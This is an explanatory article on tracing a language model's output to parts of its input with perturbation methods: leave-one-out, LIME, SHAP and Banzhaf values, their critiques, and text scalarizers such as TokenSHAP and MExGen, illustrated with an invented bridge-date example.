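# Tracing generated text to its sources with LIME, SHAP and related perturbation methods

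## What does it mean to trace generated text to its source?

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a language model's input led it to write a particular piece of text. Suppose someone gives a model ten news articles and a question, and one sentence of the answer looks odd. The sentence may come from one of the articles, from a misreading of one, or from none of them. One family of methods tests this by removing something from the input, running the model again, and recording how much less likely the odd sentence becomes. Any deliberate change to the input is called a perturbation, and a perturbation that removes or masks part of the input is an ablation. The best-known perturbation methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) and SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations, 2017). Both were designed mostly for models that return one number or one label,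 such as a loan decision, whereas a language model returns text built from a long series of probabilities.

### The probability of a response

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model's vocabulary has no entry for "lower", the model may read it as "low" followed by "er". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The model outputs only these probabilities. To generate text, software picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

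The probability of a longer stretch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken with everything before it in place. The example model would continue with "all the" with probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a response R made of tokens r₁ to rₙ, written in answer to a question Q with accompanying text C, the rule is

P(R | C, Q) = P(r₁ | C, Q) × P(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

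where the bar means "given".

These products shrink quickly. In Jurafsky and Martin's *N-gram Language Models* (2026), a toy model of restaurant queries gives the sentence "I want English food" a probability of 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or 0.000031. A 200-token answer in which every token had a probability of one half would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers would round to zero. Programs therefore work with logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The log-probability is about −10.4 for the restaurant sentence and about −139 for the 200-token answer. A log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means higher confidence in the token, according to Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*.

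Logarithms also make changes easy to read. Whatever the starting value, a fall of 0.69 in log-probability means the text has become half as likely, and a fall of 2.3 means it has become a tenth as likely. The starting value is hard to interpret by itself, because a long answer's probability is the product of more factors and so tends to be lower than a short one's. Attribution methods avoid this problem by comparing the same response under different inputs.

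### Context and retrieval

The text that a model receives along with a question is its context. Models can often answer without any. A model asked where the Louvre is, for example, will usually answer correctly because that fact appeared in its training text and is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call knowledge stored this way parametric memory. *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes three problems with relying on it. Models produce plausible falsehoods, their training text presumably did not include private material such as a company's internal files or a patient's records, and they lack information about events after training ended.

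Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the common remedy. A search system fetches documents likely to be relevant to the question, and the model answers with those documents in its context. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which combined a model's parametric memory with a "non-parametric" one, a store of text that people can inspect, and replace when facts change.

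A RAG system can show its user the documents it retrieved, which helps the user check the answer. But the list does not show which documents influenced the answer, or whether any did, since the model may have answered from its parametric memory. In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) start from this gap and ask how to score each retrieved document by its influence on the response.

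### What counts as a source

"Source" has at least three meanings, and researchers use the word "attribution" for work on all of them. It can mean the part of the input that led to the text. It can mean the training data behind the text, which *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) tries to identify. It can also mean the writer, as when a teacher wants to know whether a student or a machine wrote an essay, and the tools for that are detectors and watermarks. LIME and SHAP, applied to the input, are methods for finding which part of it mattered. If a news article in the input gets a high score, that is not evidence about who wrote the answer or what the model saw in training.

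For these methods, a source is one unit of the input that can receive a score, and the person doing the tracing chooses how large the units are. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, allow a source to be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word, and mostly use sentences. They also allow the traced text to be the whole response or any unbroken stretch of it, which they call a statement. Some inputs have obvious divisions, such as retrieved documents or a series of worked examples, but others have to be divided by judgment. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, split the prompt "What are the lunar phases? What is a lunar eclipse? Explain like I'm five." into two sources, the pair of questions and the instruction about style. Someone else could reasonably have split it into three,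 which would have given three scores to interpret instead of two.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

Consider a short made-up case. The question is when a certain bridge opened, and the context has three sentences:

1. The council approved the bridge in 1931.
2. Construction began in 1933 and took four years, and the bridge opened as soon as it was finished.
3. A tram line crossed the bridge until 1958.

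The model answers, "The bridge opened in 1933," giving the date work began as the opening date. This statement came from sentence 2 in the sense that the model would have been unlikely to write "1933" without it. But in another sense the statement has no source, because nothing in the context supports it and sentence 2 implies 1937.

Worledge and colleagues saw two research communities using "attribution" for different things. One looked for documents that support a model's output, and the other looked for the training data that influenced it. They named these corroborative and contributive attribution. At first "contributive" covered only training data, and the test was to imagine the same model trained without a given document. In an appendix, they extend the idea to the prompt by asking what the output would have been if the source had not been in the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues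 adopt that version and use a misread fact to show why it matters. A corroborative method might find no supporting source, while a contributive one would lead the reader to the sentence that the model misread, which is more useful to somebody trying to work out what went wrong with the bridge.

A source can also support an answer while contributing little or nothing to it. Suppose the context contains the right opening date, but the model would have given the same date from parametric memory with no context. In principle, contributive scores should then be low for every source, but *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) found the scores of four well-known methods unreliable in this situation.

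Support is a relation between two pieces of text. Worledge and colleagues grade it by strictness: the source may contain the statement word for word, contain a paraphrase of it, or logically imply it. The same documents would support a sentence whichever model wrote it. Contribution, however, depends on the model. Another model might have read sentence 2 correctly, or might have written "1933" because of something in its training, and sentence 2 would have had a different influence in each case. Reading the documents therefore can't establish contribution, which requires an experiment on the model.

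### Leave-one-out

The simplest such experiment is leave-one-out: remove one source from the full input, leave the rest alone, and measure the change. The measurement needs a number, and the usual choice is the log-probability of the original response. Write v(S) for that number when the context holds only the set of sources S. This is the value function, and Nematov and colleagues define it as the sum

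v(S) = log P(r₁ | Q, S) + log P(r₂ | Q, S, r₁) + … + log P(rₙ | Q, S, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

If D is the full set of sources, the attribution score of source j is v(D) − v(D without j).

At each step of this test, the model receives the original response's tokens so far, even if it would now have generated different ones, and the program records the probability of the next original token. Generation usually involves chance, so two runs on identical input can give different wording. Comparing newly generated responses would mix that variation with the effect of the removal.

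With invented numbers, the bridge case might look like this:

| Sentence removed | Log-probability of "The bridge opened in 1933" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | |
| 1 (approval) | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 (construction) | −9.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 (tram line) | −1.9 | −0.1 |

A score of 7.0 means that removing sentence 2 made the statement about 1,100 times less likely. Sentence 1 hardly mattered. Sentence 3 has a slightly negative score because the statement became a little more likely when the sentence about the tram line was removed. The table doesn't indicate that the statement is false, because a correct reading of sentence 2 could have produced exactly the same pattern.

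Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes the same method with single tokens as the sources and plain probability instead of its logarithm. Plain probability works well enough for a short output, but the probabilities of a whole paragraph are so small that the differences between them are tiny too, so the logarithm is more practical. According to the notes, removing tokens can also leave unnatural text, on which the model may behave differently than usual.

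Another limit of the definition is that it measures changes in the probability of a particular wording, which can change even when the meaning doesn't. Worledge and colleagues discuss a model that gives the Moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If removing a source changed the answer to "3,475,000 meters", the content would be the same, but the log-probability of the original wording could drop a lot. They propose testing for changes in content instead, so that a change to "At least 3,000 kilometers" would count but a change of units would not.

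The other limit, as Nematov and colleagues point out, is that leave-one-out tests the removal of each source only while all the others are present. LIME and SHAP differ from it mainly in removing many different combinations of sources. Leave-one-out can also take a lot of computation. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) count n evaluations of the model for a prompt of n tokens, and they expect the direct calculation to be impractical for long prompts.

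### How much access the method needs

People call leave-one-out a black-box method because it doesn't use the model's internals, but the term covers different kinds of output. Jurafsky and Martin treat a language model as a black box that outputs a probability distribution over tokens, whereas most customers of a commercial model get only text.

Somebody who runs a model on their own hardware can feed in any response and read the probability of every token, which is all that v(S) requires. This is harder through a company's programming interface (API), even one that offers log-probabilities. The setting that Google describes returns them for the tokens in the model's output. But once sentence 2 is removed, the model may generate a different sentence, perhaps that the date is unknown, and the API will then return the probabilities for that sentence instead of the original one, which the tracer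 needs.

Some interfaces do not return log-probabilities. The evidence is mostly complaints on developer forums, though several quote the error messages. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* gives the message from OpenAI's API as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", meaning models that work through a problem at length before they answer. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, indicates that both models did return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off. On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but the newer 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describes the feature suddenly failing for someone who had been using it, so a tracing tool that depends on token probabilities can evidently stop working just as suddenly.

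Perturbation is still possible when the tracer can see only the model's text and not its probabilities. After each removal, the tracer has the model write a new answer and judges how much it differs from the original. In the bridge example, the tracer could ask the question ten times with sentence 2 and ten times without it, and count how often "1933" appears. This count is coarser than a log-probability, and it is affected by randomness in the model's sampling, which scoring a fixed response avoids.

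Methods that use gradients or attention require access to the model's internals, as Nematov and colleagues note. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to very small changes in the numbers that represent each input token. Attention methods add up the weights with which the model's layers draw on earlier tokens. Attention is also an inconsistent guide to influence. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it to pick out influential sentences, it came close to their own ablation method on one small model, Llama-3-8B, but did badly on another, Phi-3-mini.

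## How do LIME and SHAP turn changes in output into scores?

Leave-one-out can miss a source's influence when another source carries the same information. Suppose the context about the bridge now has three sentences. A and B both give its opening year as 1937, C describes the tram line, and the model answers, "The bridge opened in 1937." With invented numbers again, let the log-probability v of this answer be −1 when the context contains A, B or both, and −5 when it contains neither. Removing any single sentence leaves the date in the context, so v stays at −1 and all three leave-one-out scores are 0. Yet v is 4 higher with all three sentences than with none, so the context makes the answer about 55 times as likely.

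Three sentences make eight possible combinations, including the empty one, and leave-one-out uses only four of them. LIME and SHAP can use all eight, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give each one.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME as a way to explain single predictions of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A large model is too complicated to describe as a whole, but it may behave quite simply for inputs close to one particular text. LIME therefore fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the original model in that neighbourhood, and the numbers in the formula become the scores. For a text it works like this:

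1. Describe every shortened version of the text by a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each that is missing. The original text is all ones.
2. Create many shortened versions at random, drawing first how many words to keep and then which ones.
3. Run the model on each version and record the output, such as the probability of one category.
4. Give each version a weight according to how close it is to the original.
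5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the ones and zeros, counting the versions with high weights for more.

With sources in place of words, and v in place of the category's probability, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(S) × (v(S) − g(S))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the sampled sets of sources. The formula has the form g(S) = w₀ + the sum of wⱼ for every source j in S. Each wⱼ is the attribution score of one source, and the intercept w₀ is the prediction for an empty context. The weight π(S) is an exponential kernel,

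π(S) = exp(−D(S)² / σ²)

in which D(S) is the distance between the shortened version and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.

The last term, Ω(g), penalises complicated formulas. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite whenever more than K words had nonzero scores, so the reader sees at most K scores. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so they chose the words with the lasso, a type of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and then refitted the weights of those words by ordinary least squares.

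"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, includes a test on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of messages kept out of its training. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the Atheism group, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the data. The paper also notes that no linear formula will imitate a model well if the model is far from linear even close to the original text, and it suggests measuring the fit and reporting it with the scores.

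Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out mathematically what scores the procedure produces. LIME's standard software for text creates 5,000 versions by default, and when it removes a word it removes every occurrence. The weight then depends only on the fraction t of distinct words that are missing:

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)), with ν = 0.25 by default

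A version missing a tenth of the words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores approach fixed values as the number of versions grows, and derived a formula for those values. They checked the formula on models simple enough that the right answer is obvious. If a model only detects whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and all others 0. If a model responds to "food", or to "about" and "everything" together, those three words get large scores and the rest get scores near zero. For a linear model, a word's score is about 1.36 times its real contribution.

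Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee requires a number of versions that grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and at the default setting it includes a further factor of about 10⁶⁹. This is evidently far more than needed, because in their experiments on texts with around 30 distinct words, 5,000 versions gave scores close to the predicted ones. Choosing the kernel width ν is a more practical problem. They know of no principled way to do it, and in one of their examples the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. They analysed models that work from word frequencies, so their reassuring results may not hold for language models, in which the effect of one sentence can depend on all the others.

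### Equal weights and Banzhaf values

The bridge example has only eight combinations, so a tracer can try them all and see the effect of the weights without sampling noise. If every combination has the same weight and there is no penalty for complexity, the best linear formula gives A and B a score of 2 each and C a score of 0, with an intercept of −4.

| Dates in the context | True v | Formula | Error |
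|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | −4 | +1 |
| A only | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| B only | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Both | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Adding C changes nothing, so the formula misses all eight true values by exactly 1. If A and B have equal scores, a linear formula must add as much for the second date as for the first, but the model gained nothing from the second. So a high score can come from a formula that fits badly.

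To see why this is the best fit, look at the errors. In an equally weighted least-squares fit, the errors must sum to zero over all combinations, and also over the combinations that contain any given source. Here they do both. It follows that they sum to zero over the combinations that lack the source too. The formula therefore has the same average as v among the sets with source j, and the same average as v among the sets without it. The gap between the formula's two averages is exactly wⱼ, because every other source is present in half the sets on each side and cancels out. So

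wⱼ = (average v over sets with j) − (average v over sets without j)

For A this is −1 − (−3) = 2. The quantity on the right is the Banzhaf value, which grew out of a measure of voters' power from the 1960s. Hammer and Holzman proved that the equally weighted fit always produces it, according to Faigle and Grabisch (2016) in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*. With many sources, there are too many combinations to run them all, but a fit to a random sample gives an estimate. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves that, for n sources, a number of evaluations proportional to n log n is enough to keep the error within a known bound.

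Banzhaf values don't always add up to the total change in v. They do in the bridge example, where 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. But suppose the model needed all three sentences to work out the date, so that v was −1 with all of them and −5 in every other case. For any given sentence, v would average −4 over the four sets that contain it and −5 over the four that don't. Each sentence would get a Banzhaf value of 1, for a sum of 3, although the total change is still 4. Leave-one-out would give each sentence 4, for a sum of 12. The sum of Banzhaf values also falls short when three or more sources repeat the same fact.

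### Shapley values

SHAP is built on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. For context attribution, the players are the sources and the earnings are the change in v. If the sources are added to an empty context one at a time, each source gets credit for the change in v when it is added. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

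Three sentences can be added in six orders. In three of them, A comes before B and raises v by 4, and B then adds nothing. In the other three, the reverse happens. C never changes v. Averaging over the six orders gives Shapley values of 2 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C.

The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same sources come before j:

φⱼ = Σ [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × (v(S with j added) − v(S))

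Here the sum runs over every set S that lacks j, d is the number of sources, and s is the number of sources in S. The fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before j. For sentence A, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains only B or only C, and 1/3 when S contains both. A adds 4 when S is empty or contains only C, and nothing otherwise, so its value is 4/3 + 4/6 = 2.

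Banzhaf values average the same differences but count every set S equally. This difference in weighting matters more as the number of sources grows. With 20 sources, the Shapley value weights a source's effect in an otherwise empty context by 1/20, while the Banzhaf value weights it by 1/524,288. Most subsets of the other 19 sources contain about half of them, so Banzhaf values mostly reflect a source's effect in half-full contexts. When all three sentences are necessary, each has a Shapley value of 4/3, and the three values sum to 4.

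Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, list the properties, or axioms, that make Shapley values attractive:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between v with all sources and v with none.
- Symmetry: two sources that make the same difference in every combination get the same score.
- Dummy: a source that never makes any difference gets 0.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each source's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

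Only the Shapley value has all of these properties, though the Banzhaf value has all but efficiency. Additivity is convenient for text because v is a sum over tokens, so a source's score for a sentence is the sum of its scores for the tokens in that sentence. The axioms require v(S) to be a fixed number. If the tracer measures it from freshly sampled text, even two identical source sentences can get different scores.

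Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used a somewhat different list. Their main addition was consistency, which requires that a source's score not fall if the model changes so that the source contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They pointed out that LIME and several other methods all explain a prediction by a linear formula over ones and zeros. They showed that, among such formulas, only the one with Shapley values as its weights is consistent and gives scores that add up correctly.

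SHAP also needs a definition of a missing input, because a loan model, for example, cannot run with the income field blank. It defines v(S) as the model's average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. In practice, the software fills in the missing inputs with values from other people's records, as if the inputs were independent of one another. With a language model, the tracer can delete a sentence and run the model on the remaining text.

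### One regression, several sets of weights

Averaging over orders looks very different from fitting a line, but Lundberg and Lee found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, drops the complexity penalty and gives a set of s sources, out of d in total, the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, s) × s × (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of different sets of that size. Economists had an equivalent result by 1988, which Faigle and Grabisch credit to Charnes and colleagues.

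The weight is infinite for the empty context and the full one, because s or d − s is zero. The formula must therefore match v exactly at those two points, which makes the scores add up to the total change. Among the other sets, very small and very large ones get the most weight. With 15 sources, a set of one has a weight of 1/15 and a set of seven has a weight of 1/25,740. But there are 6,435 sets of seven, so their combined weight is a quarter of that of the 15 single sources.

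In the bridge example, KernelSHAP's formula has an intercept of −5 and scores of 2, 2 and 0. It is exact when the context has both dates or neither, and off by 2 when it has only one. The equally weighted fit gives the same scores but is off by 1 everywhere. The scores happen to match here because only A and B affect v, and the Shapley and Banzhaf weights are identical for two sources.

Covert and colleagues showed that leave-one-out is also a special case of this regression, with weight only on the full context and the contexts that lack one source. The table shows the scores under five choices of weights. The second row applies LIME's default text kernel to all eight combinations, without LIME's random sampling or penalty.

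| Combinations that count | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, and one sentence missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight, with LIME's default kernel | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| All eight, equally (Banzhaf) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All eight, with KernelSHAP's weights (Shapley) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Empty context, and one sentence alone | 4 | 4 | 0 |

LIME's kernel gives more weight to nearly complete contexts, where one date makes the other redundant, so the scores of A and B move closer to the zeros they get from leave-one-out. It also gives C a slightly negative score, although C never changes v. As Covert and colleagues note, the dummy property holds for the Shapley and Banzhaf weights but not for weights in general. All five rows describe the same model and answer, so a score of 0.92 or 4 means little unless the reader knows which combinations were used to compute it.

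### Estimating Shapley values from random orders

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires computing v for every combination of sources, and 20 sources have 1,048,576 combinations. KernelSHAP avoids this by fitting its regression to a sample of combinations. Permutation sampling, the other common shortcut, adds the sources one by one in a random order, records how much v changes at each step, and averages each source's changes over many orders. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the method for general games to a 2009 paper by Castro and colleagues, who later added error bounds for when the variance or range of the changes is known.

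A single order gives scores with the correct sum, because each step starts where the previous one ended, so the intermediate values cancel when the scores are added. *Shapley Values* (2025) uses a stronger result, that if the sources fall into groups that do not affect one another, a single order gives the correct total for every group. In the bridge example, the order A, C, B gives A a score of 4 and the others 0. The individual scores for A and B are wrong, but their total of 4 is correct, and so is C's score.

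*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes pairing each order with its reverse, which can improve the estimate with little extra computation. A source that comes early in one order comes late in the other, so the errors tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel. In this example they cancel completely. The order A, C, B gives 4 to A, the reverse gives 4 to B, and the averages for A, B and C are 2, 2 and 0. Errors rarely cancel completely in real contexts, and the pairing reduces the variance only when the two results are negatively correlated.

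### Are Shapley values explanations?

The axioms single out one way of dividing up v, but they don't show that the shares explain what the model did. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values are, in general, poorly suited to providing such explanations.

Part of their argument concerns missing inputs. Suppose a model's inputs are two numbers and their product. Replacing only the product with a value from another record creates an input that could never occur, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how it handles real ones. The alternative, estimating the missing input from the known ones, requires a separate model of how the inputs are related. It can also give credit to an input that the original model ignores, if that input predicts one the model uses.

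The scores also depend on what counts as an input. For example, if a model uses age and income, age's score is the average of its effect on its own and its effect when income is already known. Adding a second column that copies income raises the weight of the second effect from half to two thirds, although the model's predictions stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when two inputs are interchangeable, equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders, and that estimating missing inputs from the known ones does not fix this.

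Kumar and colleagues also doubt that the scores help anyone decide what to do. In one of their examples the output is 2 − (x − 1)², and a person with x = 1 gets a score of +2. The output is already at its peak there, so any change to x would lower it, but the positive score suggests that a higher x would be better. They add that people usually want to know why something happened instead of a particular alternative, and an average over all possible alternatives may not tell them. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and used it anyway to judge whether a model was ready.

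The objection about x mostly doesn't apply to context attribution, because a sentence is either in the context or absent and can't be increased slightly. Deleting text also avoids the choice between two ways of filling gaps, though a paragraph with a sentence missing may be just as unusual an input for a model as an impossible record. But the scores still depend just as much on what counts as an input, since the tracer decides how to divide the context into sources.

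Covert and colleagues, two of whom had introduced SHAP, argue that the Shapley value is the most complete of the available summaries because it divides the whole change in v among the sources and accounts for interactions between them. Removing one input at a time can give scores near zero to sources that matter a great deal together, as it does with A and B. They accept that the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf values may depend on the use. Their argument is convincing as a comparison between scoring rules, but it doesn't establish whether any single number per source is enough.

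*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant input can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and so rank above it. The proof concerns functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. An input is irrelevant if it appears in none of the minimal rules that explain a result, where a minimal rule is a set of input values that guarantees the result and from which nothing can be dropped. A developer can also deliberately build a model for which LIME and SHAP give misleading scores.

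### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves the most general negative results. They apply to every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness is another name for efficiency. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

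Bilodeau and colleagues studied whether the scores alone can show if a small increase in one input would raise or lower a model's output. They considered the probability of being right about a model whose output rises plus the probability of being right about one whose output falls. A coin toss gives ½ + ½ = 1, and they proved that no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a higher sum across all the models in a moderately rich class, such as neural networks. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours, including "the output changes" and "the output stays the same".

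The proof relies on the fact that a SHAP score depends partly on the model's output far from the case being explained, at the inputs that stand in for missing ones. One can keep the model's behaviour near the case fixed and change it elsewhere to give the score any value. Two models can therefore have identical scores even if one's output rises near the case and the other's falls.

The theorems rule out two common inferences: that a positive score means increasing the input will increase the output, and that a score of zero means the model is insensitive to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers made the second inference, treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

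The failures also occur in ordinary trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to predict how the outputs would respond to changes. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as chance. In a simple family of one-variable formulas, the sign of the score was wrong at least a quarter of the time.

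The proofs assume inputs that vary continuously, and the authors expect the same result for inputs with more than a few distinct values. A source is either present or absent, so the theorems do not directly cover scores for sentences, but the same two inferences still fail. Sentence A has a Shapley value of 2, yet removing it from the full context changes nothing. The opposite failure occurs when two sentences each raise v from −5 to −1 alone but contradict each other, so that v falls back to −5 when both are present. Both have a Shapley value of 0, yet removing either one raises v by 4.

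*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that linear scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that scores for groups can work. The bridge example fits this pattern. If A and B are treated as one source and kept or removed together, a formula with an intercept of −5 and a score of 4 for the pair is exactly right in every case.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. Enough runs on changed inputs will show how the model responds to a change, whatever the scores are. This can take many runs when the inputs are continuous. In their example, checking whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs took roughly 20,000 evaluations. Testing the removal of a particular sentence takes only two, one with the sentence and one without, and needs no surrogate model or axioms.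 It is hard to know which removals to test, because the number of combinations doubles with each added source, but scores can help with that choice. In the bridge example, the Shapley values of 2, 2 and 0 are a reason to test removing A and B together, and doing so takes v from −1 to −5.

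## How are these methods applied when the output is text?

LIME and SHAP need a number from every model call, but a language model returns text. Applying them therefore requires a rule that turns text into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this rule a scalarizer. One common scalarizer computes the probability of the original response under each changed input. The other has the model write a new response to each changed input and measures how similar it is to the original.

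### Scoring the original response

The value function v(S) in the earlier examples is the log-probability of the original response. Researchers call this way of scoring teacher forcing, a term from language model training. To trace a single token or a statement, the program adds up the log-probabilities of only those tokens, with all the earlier original tokens still in place. Some methods divide the sum by the number of tokens, which changes the size of the scores but not their order because the response stays the same.

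Teacher forcing is also faster than generating a new response. The program already has the full response, so it can feed in the prompt and response together and read all the probabilities from one pass through the model. Generating a new response takes one pass per token.

Scoring every output token separately gives a table of scores instead of a list, with a row for each input token and a column for each output token. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has eight tokens. A six-token answer would give 8 × 6 = 48 scores. Adding together the columns for a statement's tokens gives each input token's score for that statement.

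The open-source library Captum automates five perturbation methods for language models, according to its *LLM Attribution Classes*: feature ablation (its version of leave-one-out), exact Shapley values, Shapley values from sampling, LIME and KernelSHAP. The first three return scores for each output token and for the full response, while LIME and KernelSHAP return scores only for the full response. To trace one statement with LIME, a user can put the earlier part of the response in the fixed part of the input and give Captum the statement as the target. Captum scores log-probability by default but can use plain probability instead. If the user supplies no response, Captum generates one of at most 25 tokens, so the user has to supply any longer response. By default, Captum also feeds in the response token by token. Using a single pass is faster but may give slightly different scores.

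Deleting a token leaves a gap that can make the remaining text ungrammatical. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid this by averaging over everything that could have stood in the token's place. For a prompt p and a response r, the score of one prompt token is

log P(r | p) − log Σ P(r | p′) × P(p′ | the other prompt tokens)

where p′ runs over the versions of the prompt with a different vocabulary entry in that position, including the original one. Likely replacements count for more than unlikely ones. The sum has as many terms as the vocabulary has entries, which is about 200,000 for GPT-5, and each term requires token probabilities that many commercial models don't provide.

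### Comparing new responses

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) needs only the model's text output. It removes tokens from the prompt, has the model answer each shortened prompt, and compares each new answer with the original. The value function is the cosine similarity between the two answers' TF-IDF vectors, which record how often each word occurs and give extra weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for answers with no words in common.

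TokenSHAP runs every prompt that lacks exactly one token, plus a random sample of other combinations. A token's score is the average similarity over the prompts that contain it minus the average over those that don't, and the program then rescales the scores. When all combinations count equally, this difference is the token's Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value that the method's name suggests. Without the random sample, the method ranks the tokens exactly as leave-one-out would.

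Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that sampling more token combinations made TokenSHAP's scores more accurate only once the sample covered about 40% of all possible combinations, which is more than 400,000 responses for a 20-token prompt. They also inserted random words into prompts and checked whether those words scored lower than the original ones. The original words scored higher by an average of 0.033 with TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words, and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should produce a gap near zero, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be noise.

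The two kinds of scalarizer can disagree, partly because log-probability falls even when only the wording changes. To see how this affects the scores in the bridge example, let sentence A be "The bridge opened in 1937", B "Cars first crossed the bridge in 1937" and C "Construction began in 1933". The original response is "The bridge opened in 1937." The log-probabilities below are invented, and the similarities are cosines of plain word counts.

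| Removed | New response | Log-probability of the original | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The bridge opened in 1937. | −1 | 1.00 |
| A | Cars first crossed it in 1937. | −4 | 0.37 |
| A and B | The bridge opened in 1933. | −9 | 0.80 |

Removing A makes the original wording about a twentieth as likely, although the new response gives the same date. Log-probability therefore exaggerates the change in content, but it falls further when the date is wrong. Word similarity rates the response with the wrong date as closer to the original than the correct paraphrase. Under this measure, adding B when A is absent lowers v by 0.43, so B's contribution is negative in this case even though it supplies the right date.

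The scores can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose removing a source lowers the probability of "1937" from 0.99 to 0.60. Software that always picks the most likely token will still write "1937", so any measure of similarity will give the source a score of 0, while teacher forcing will give it 0.50. If the software instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will sometimes write another date, but the scores will be noisier.

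### MExGen

MExGen, the system of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, lets the tracer choose among several scalarizers. Log Prob is the average log-probability of the original response's tokens. The other five use only text:

- Sim compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each response's meaning.
- BERT, short for BERTScore, compares the responses using embeddings of their individual tokens.
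- BART has a separate language model compute the probability of the original response given the new one.
- SUMM does the same with a model trained to summarise.
- Log NLI has a separate model estimate the log-odds that the original response implies the new one.

In the bridge example, Log NLI should recognise that "The bridge opened in 1937" does not imply that it opened in 1933. But it could miss a loss of detail, because the original sentence implies "The bridge opened in the 1930s."

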